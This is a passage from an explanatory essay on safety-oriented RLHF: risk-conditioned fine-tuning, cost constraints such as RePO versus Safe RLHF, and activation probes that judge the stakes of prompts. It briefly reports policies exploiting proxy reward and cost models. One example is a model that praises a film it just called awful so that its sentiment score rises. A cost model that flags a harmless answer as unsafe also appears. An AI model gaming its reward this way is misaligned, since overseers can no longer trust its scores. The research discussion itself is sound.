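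Chaudhary and colleagues trained for one risk level at a time. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a policy that takes α as an input along with the prompt. A small network converts α into a mixture of weight adjustments. For their main model, the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the additions increased the parameter count by about 1%. They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at levels in between. These are the CVaR scores at two of the test levels, where higher is better:

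| Policy | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

With this policy, an operator could set the risk level α for each request, using a small α for medical questions and a large one for fiction. But the method does not choose α, and Liu and colleagues describe the choice as an unsolved calibration problem. Training sampled α independently of the prompt, so the experiments did not test whether matching α to the stakes improves results. β was the same at every risk level.

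The results are also only weak evidence that α needs to vary. On the safety task, the policy trained only for the cautious setting, α = 0.1, did almost as well as the risk-conditioned policy at both test levels. The gap was larger on film reviews, where the α = 0.1 policy scored 0.11 lower at α = 0.8, but the standard deviation between training runs was at least 0.2.

### Harms that the reward does not register

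Both methods use the proxy reward to decide which responses are the worst. If the reward model gives a dangerous answer a high score, that answer is not among the worst, so risk-averse training does nothing to discourage it. In the three-response example, B has the lowest proxy score, while C has the highest proxy score but the lowest true quality. Training on the worst scores would make B less likely and leave C at least as likely as before.

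One of Chaudhary and colleagues' published examples shows a milder version of this problem. The prompt was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, then ended with "The acting". The risk-averse model continued that the acting "was fantastic" and went on to praise the story. The reward measured only sentiment, so the score rose from −2.99 for the prompt to 0.69 for the continuation even though the resulting review contradicts itself.

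Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on reward and cost models, which optimization might exploit. As a check, they asked a separate language model to rate the responses, and it ranked the methods in broadly the same order. This makes it less likely that optimization exploited one scorer, though the scorers could share errors. Pessimism about reward-model error can lower a dangerous answer's score, but only if the developer's estimate of uncertainty is high for that answer.

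### Safety on average and safety on every prompt

Some developers train a second model, called the cost model, to score how harmful each response is, with positive scores for unsafe responses and negative scores for safe ones. They then train the language model to maximize reward while keeping the average score at or below zero.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out that when a constraint applies to the average cost, very safe responses can make up for unsafe ones, which they call "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint although the second response is unsafe. Their method, RePO, penalizes the average of max(cost, 0), so safe responses count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones.

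They compared RePO with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average. Late in training on Alpaca-7B, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe under the average constraint, compared with only a few under RePO. The gap was smaller on test prompts. The last column gives GPT-4o's verdicts, which mostly concern a different set of prompts:

| Model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
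|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs, but Safe RLHF produced more than twice as many unsafe responses. The change in the constraint may not explain the whole difference. Peng and colleagues took the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B from an earlier public release, and for Llama they used a learning rate 2.5 times higher with RePO than with Safe RLHF.

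Both methods used β = 0.05 on Llama, so RePO's gains did not come from tightening the KL limit. Removing unsafe responses takes little divergence when they are rare. If the reference model gives an unsafe response 1% of the time, eliminating those responses while keeping the relative odds of the others unchanged requires a divergence of −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats. A developer who can reliably identify the unsafe responses can therefore remove them without a tight overall limit.

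Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, defend constraining the average cost. They argue that enforcing safety on every sample would mean optimizing against the single worst violation among all possible responses, which would be brittle. Their penalty is λ·max(average cost − d, 0), where d is the permitted average. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and R and λ is at least R/ε, the average cost exceeds d by at most ε. But because the maximum is taken after averaging, safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. For two responses with costs of −10 and 5, and d = 0, their penalty is zero, while RePO's is 2.5λ.

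Errors in the cost model support Pandit and colleagues' concern about brittleness. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. An existing cost model rated this response unsafe, apparently because of its keywords. If a cost model wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, about 72% of batches of 128 will contain at least one false violation. A strict rule would make training respond to these false violations every time.

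This argument is stronger against a strict rule than against RePO, which averages the violations. One false alarm in a batch of 128 adds only 1/128 of its cost to the penalty. RePO also caps the weight on the penalty, so it does not guarantee that every response is safe, although that is its stated aim. In Peng and colleagues' tests, RePO raised the helpfulness scores that the reward model gave both models, so any false alarms did not make training collapse.

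A compromise would be to constrain average harm within each class of prompt. Safe answers about cooking could then no longer offset unsafe ones about medicine, but errors on single responses would still average out. By the Lagrangian argument, each class would have its own penalty on harm, higher where the constraint is harder to meet, without any change to β.

### Judging the stakes of a prompt

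Any rule based on stakes needs someone or something to estimate them. For training, people or a slow language model can label the prompts in advance. A system that chooses N or α for live requests has to estimate the stakes of each one quickly.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could have serious consequences. The model already computes these activations when it answers, so the probes need about a millionth of the computation that a separate language model would. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model classifier detected 55%.

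If 500 of 10,000 prompts were high-stakes, the probe would catch 215, miss 285, and wrongly flag 95 ordinary prompts. It would probably do worse in real use, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from the test data. GPT-4o supplied the labels, although manual checks mostly agreed with them.

The right threshold depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If giving a high-stakes prompt too loose a limit does 20 times as much damage as giving an ordinary prompt too tight a limit, the developer should tighten the limit whenever the probability of high stakes exceeds 1 in 21. The classifier would then need to catch many more high-stakes prompts and accept more false alarms. If it flagged 20% of ordinary prompts, or 1,900, about four in five flagged prompts would be ordinary even if it caught all 500 high-stakes ones.

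McKenzie and colleagues suggest using a language model to classify the cases where a probe's prediction is least certain. This combination did better than either classifier alone at a range of computing budgets. Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the intended use also improved the probes.

The text of a prompt doesn't always reveal the stakes. A student and the parent of a sick child could ask the same question about a drug dose. An operator such as a hospital may know the context better than a general classifier, and users know their own situations best. But Liu and colleagues warn that people could choose a high α to make a model less cautious. They recommend restricting medical, legal and emergency uses to a range of risk levels that the operator has tested, and recording the choices.

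Even a perfect classifier of stakes wouldn't fully settle how much optimization to allow, because the case for a tighter limit depends on how the potential harm compares with the potential benefit. The classifier would flag a question even if a good answer could do as much good as a bad one could do harm. If benefit and harm have grown equally, a risk-neutral developer should allow that question at least as much optimization as an ordinary one.

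### Worse answers to serious questions

If the limit is tighter on high-stakes prompts, people with serious questions get answers that training has improved less. In the quantilizer example, a tenfold increase in harm lowered the mean proxy score from 1.75 standard deviations above the reference mean to the reference mean itself. If most of that gain was real, users lose it where a good answer matters most. The reference model can also cause harm through ignorance or missed warnings, which further optimization might correct.

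This objection is weaker when the reward model is unreliable on high-stakes prompts, since much of the apparent improvement would not be real. But then the main reason for the tighter limit is the unreliability, and that reason would also apply to low-stakes prompts with equally unreliable rewards.

Higher stakes also make better grading more valuable. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 4, a better judge could raise the net benefit from 0.1 to 0.4, a gain of 0.3. By the same formula, doubling the stakes quadruples that gain to 1.2, because each improvement is worth twice as much and the best policy moves further. Expert review that is too expensive for slogans could therefore be worthwhile for drug doses, where it would let the developer loosen the limit instead of tightening it.
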